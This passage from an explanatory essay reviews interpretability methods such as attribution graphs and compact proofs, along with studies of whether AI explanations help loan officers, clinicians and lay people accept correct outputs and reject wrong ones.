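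To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes" that correct for the exact difference between the imitation and the real model. The outputs then match perfectly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. The graph also takes the model's attention as given, so it shows what information moved between words but not why.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A program prunes it, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may remain, and people then sort the important nodes by hand into groups such as "Texas".

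Experiments on the model itself, like the one that swapped Texas for California, can confirm a mechanism someone has found, but they can't show that there are no others. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. If their method found nothing wrong with a model, they would treat that as a "very modest update" against the model being dangerous, because they could easily have missed a problem. They call the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses their most consistent finding.

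Other groups have since repeated the work, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes free software for it, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers from five organisations reviewed the results on the website Neuronpedia, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They reproduced many of the original findings but report that error nodes often block the path they want to trace. They also describe the graphs as "execution traces", meaning that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other evidence suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs break this method into what looks like a table of separate answers, so an explanation can be accurate for each prompt and still miss the general method.

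### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

To guarantee something about every input, researchers need a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much shorter a proof can be when researchers understand the network. They trained 151 tiny models to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and give the largest. A computer can try all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs, which proves that the models are right 99.92% of the time on average and takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations.

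The researchers also worked out how the models do the task. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually wins. They used this explanation to write shorter proofs. Wherever the explanation didn't settle what part of a model would do, they had to assume the worst case for the guarantee to hold.

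One kind of proof used only part of the explanation, namely that the model's calculation splits into a few separate paths. It took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Another kind used the whole explanation, took about 2 million operations and guaranteed 70.2%. Compared with using none of the explanation, using part of it made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Using the rest made the proof another 16 times shorter but lowered the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

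The guarantee weakened because the explanation was only approximately true. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. The method can therefore be used to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* recommends it because it tests accuracy and simplicity together. Teams led by Wilson Wu and Louis Jaburi have continued the work. However, even a good grade describes only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't identify any of them.

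Small errors are the main obstacle to proving that an explanation of a larger model is accurate. Suppose a network has 10,000 parts, and an explanation is wrong about each by 1 unit, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the total error is typically around 100. But a proof has to allow for a total error of 10,000 unless there is a reason the errors must cancel.

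Gross and colleagues met this problem even in their tiny models. They simplified each of the tables of weights that together determine the head's attention. Their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why errors don't build up. As one remedy, they suggest estimating what typically happens instead of proving what must happen. This could make the argument much shorter, but the estimate might not hold for rare inputs on which the errors all point the same way.

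## Whether explanations help people trust the right outputs

A loan officer with ten minutes per file sees an estimate from the bank's network, perhaps with a short explanation, and either accepts it or overrules it. She won't read a proof about the network, and even an accurate explanation is of little use to her if she still accepts the network's mistakes.

### A test for explanations

An explanation helps if people accept correct outputs more often and wrong outputs less often. We can't tell whether this happens by asking people how much they trust a system or by counting how often they follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network makes one recommendation for each of 100 files, and 60 are right.

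| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 60) | 45 | 51 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 40) | 15 | 27 |
| All recommendations accepted (of 100) | 60 | 78 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 70 | 64 |

With explanations, the officers accept six more correct recommendations but also twelve more wrong ones. They trust the network more but make worse decisions. Accepting wrong outputs is a form of over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance on language models as relying on them more than their capabilities warrant.

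The same explanations would look successful if the network were more accurate. If it were right on 90 files, and the officers accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, their right decisions would rise from about 74 to about 80, even though they would be no better at spotting mistakes. The bank would get 90 right by following the network's recommendations without the officers.

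### A visible model whose mistakes people missed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. The experiments varied whether people saw the weights or only the predicted price, and whether the model used two facts or eight. The two-fact and eight-fact versions gave almost identical predictions for the apartments in the test.

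People who saw the weights of the two-fact version were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact version with its weights hidden, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

The model also had a flaw visible in its weights. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who didn't. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also made larger errors. A second experiment with 750 new people and lower prices replicated both results.

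The people who were best at predicting the model were among the worst at noticing its mistake, even though Páez uses both abilities to judge understanding.

The explanation was perfectly faithful because it was the model itself, so the problem was how people used it. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing that the apartment was odd. In their fourth experiment, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

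Doctors can fail to use an explanation in much the same way. In a 2023 randomised trial in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest x-ray the model relied on.

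The researchers also deliberately trained biased models, including one that gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To spot the fault, a clinician still had to work out that a bright patch over bone meant the model was responding to age.

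The difference of about 2 points between the two groups was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with heatmaps making results almost 3 points worse or about 7 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out an effect, but even a 7-point improvement would not have fully offset the damage.

### Persuasive explanations that don't describe the model

An explanation can also persuade people without describing how the model reached its answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were favourable, judging whether book reviews were favourable, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

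The study used questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was much more accurate. In one of them, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Any explanation that made those people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. Also highlighting the words that LIME identified as most influential gave 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

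That average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on their own.

One of the researchers wrote the LSAT explanations because no program available to them could write good ones. The researcher condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and made up a supporting argument for every other option. People saw the argument for whichever option the AI had chosen. These explanations had no explanatory faithfulness because they were unrelated to the AI's calculation, but people still followed them to wrong answers.

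A bank would need different remedies for these two kinds of failure. More faithful explanations wouldn't have helped people who overlooked a flaw in a model they could see in full, and displaying an invented argument more clearly would only make it more convincing.

### What later studies add

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies from 27 articles in which people chose among fixed options. AI with explanations improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation over having no help, but by 0.09 of a standard deviation over AI alone. If people's scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, adding explanations to the AI raises them by about one point.

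Even this small average gain is probably an overestimate. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. The gain didn't differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. Haag measured overall accuracy, so the small average could reflect the same mixture of gains and losses that Bansal and colleagues found.

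Explanations usually add little in studies of doctors too, with exceptions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding SmoothGrad maps as explanations raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports a study that measured how well clinicians both accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, and explanations improved their performance.

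One possible reason for the poor average is that in most experiments people never learn whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review, which had found that people with AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the studies had conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, teams did clearly worse than their better member, by 0.31 of a standard deviation. With both explanations and feedback, teams did better than their better member by 0.3, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

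None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those studies could account for the difference. The measure also compares the team with its better member, rather than teams given explanations with teams given none. Bansal and colleagues gave people feedback after every answer, and their teams did better than either member alone, but teams without explanations did just as well.

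A loan officer would also get little feedback, because loans take years to repay and refused applicants never show whether they would have repaid.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how such arguments affected 308 people, using factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Some people also saw links to sources. The table gives the percentage of people's final answers that were right.

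| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit when the model was wrong.

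Only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would mean just under half live there. People did better when an explanation contained a contradiction like this, but a better model would presumably make fewer of them.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a case where written explanations did help people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. The study gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that 60% were right. People who saw only the answers accepted 62.5% of the correct ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. With explanations written by the model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Their overall accuracy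 rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the model's 60%. Explanations by human experts, taken from the study by Bansal and colleagues, raised it only to 55.5%.

In one experiment with visual puzzles, by contrast, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. The 27 participants had to find the missing panel in a pattern. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a written argument. In a second experiment with the puzzles, people who read written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI gave each option, though the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant.

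The contrast probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. The reader can go back to the passage and see whether the conclusion follows. How ChatGPT-5 reached its answer doesn't matter much, because the reader is checking the argument, not the model. Marta's officer can't check a sentence about how the network weighed card debt, because nothing in the file shows whether it is true.

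The LSAT result needs to be replicated. Each group had only 20 people, and the puzzles used different models, so the task may not be the only cause of the difference in results. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting mistakes, which is probably an error. Even the best group corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers.

Written reasoning has also helped specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases. Their accuracy was 7.2% higher when the model gave step-by-step reasoning with its diagnosis than when it gave a diagnosis alone, and 9.7% higher than when it compared several possible diagnoses. Radiologists have the images and the training to check such reasoning. But their higher accuracy could still come partly from following a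 good model more often, so it doesn't show whether they caught more of its mistakes.

### Whether trust and scrutiny conflict

These results fit the philosophical argument in *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* that asking for AI to be both explained and trusted is asking for incompatible things. An explanation works only if the loan officer reads it critically and asks whether it makes sense for this applicant. But the paper adopts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, a disposition to put doubts about something's reliability out of mind. A climber who trusts a rope, for example, doesn't inspect it at every step. So a bank that wants its officer to trust the network and also examine its explanations is asking her to question the network while putting her doubts about it out of mind.

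The experiment with the factual questions offers some support. When the model was wrong, people had a follow-up question 65% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 28% of the time if it added an explanation. Although the explanation gave people something to examine, it seems to have made them feel that they didn't need to examine it.

One reply is that scrutiny and trust don't contradict each other if scrutiny comes first and trust later. Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi argue that an explanation fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that a system is trustworthy and helps lead the person to rely on the system without monitoring it. A loan officer could examine several hundred explanations, find that they hold up, and then reasonably stop checking. But if the bank later begins lending to recent arrivals, her trust will be based on cases unlike the new ones, and she won't be reading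 the explanations that might have alerted her.

The officer could also trust some outputs and question others. If she knows that the network does well on people with full credit histories, she can accept those estimates quickly and question the ones for files with missing information. But someone has to tell her where the network is reliable.

Another reply is that one person can trust the system while someone else scrutinises it. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* itself suggests giving the two tasks to different people. An officer could rely on auditors who have examined the network, much as patients rely on drug regulators.

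The apartment experiments show why this might work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their odd apartments by reading the model's weights and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. Showing participants the same weights made them worse at catching that mistake. The researchers had time, expertise and the aim of finding a fault, while the participants were trying to estimate a price. But the officer's trust then depends on how well the auditors did their work.

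### Designs that work better, and what they cost

One way to keep people thinking for themselves is to have them decide before they see the AI's advice, which can reduce over-reliance, according to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*. In the third apartment experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. The change of order may not be the only reason, because this result is being compared with those of separate experiments.

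Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes longer, because people judge every case twice. It can also entrench their own errors. In the puzzle experiment, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. The first judgment may also become less independent over time. In a pilot for the apartment study, people saw the model between estimates, and those who saw the two-fact version began to make first guesses close to predictions they hadn't yet seen. They had apparently learned the model's rule and might have adopted its flaw too.

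Warnings about unusual cases take less of people's time, and they worked in the fourth apartment experiment. But the researchers knew which apartments were unusual. A bank would have to build a system to detect unusual files, and officers would probably learn to ignore the warnings if they came too often.

Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation with the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, the AI explained only its top choice, and when it was low, the AI also explained its second choice. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. Doubting an answer helps little if people can't find a better one. The design also doesn't address mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

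Links to sources let people correct a wrong answer as well as doubt it. They also slowed people down. When the model was wrong, people given links but no explanation took 1.39 minutes per question, compared with 0.89 for people who saw only the answer. People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were provided. The researchers had found these links to be real, relevant and generally accurate, but users can't count on that elsewhere.

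Another option is to ask people about fewer cases. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top choice was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer otherwise. People would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes, so the gain came from stopping them from overruling correct answers. The calculation used 20 people's responses, and nobody has yet tried the rule on new ones. At a bank, the rule would save the officers' time for doubtful files, but Marta's would reach them only if the network's top two choices were close for applicants with blank histories.

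A useful display for Marta's file might show the officer the blank fields before the 12%. The officer could then ask her for her records from abroad. That would take days instead of ten minutes, so a bank that wanted its officers to do it would have to stop judging them by how many files they close.
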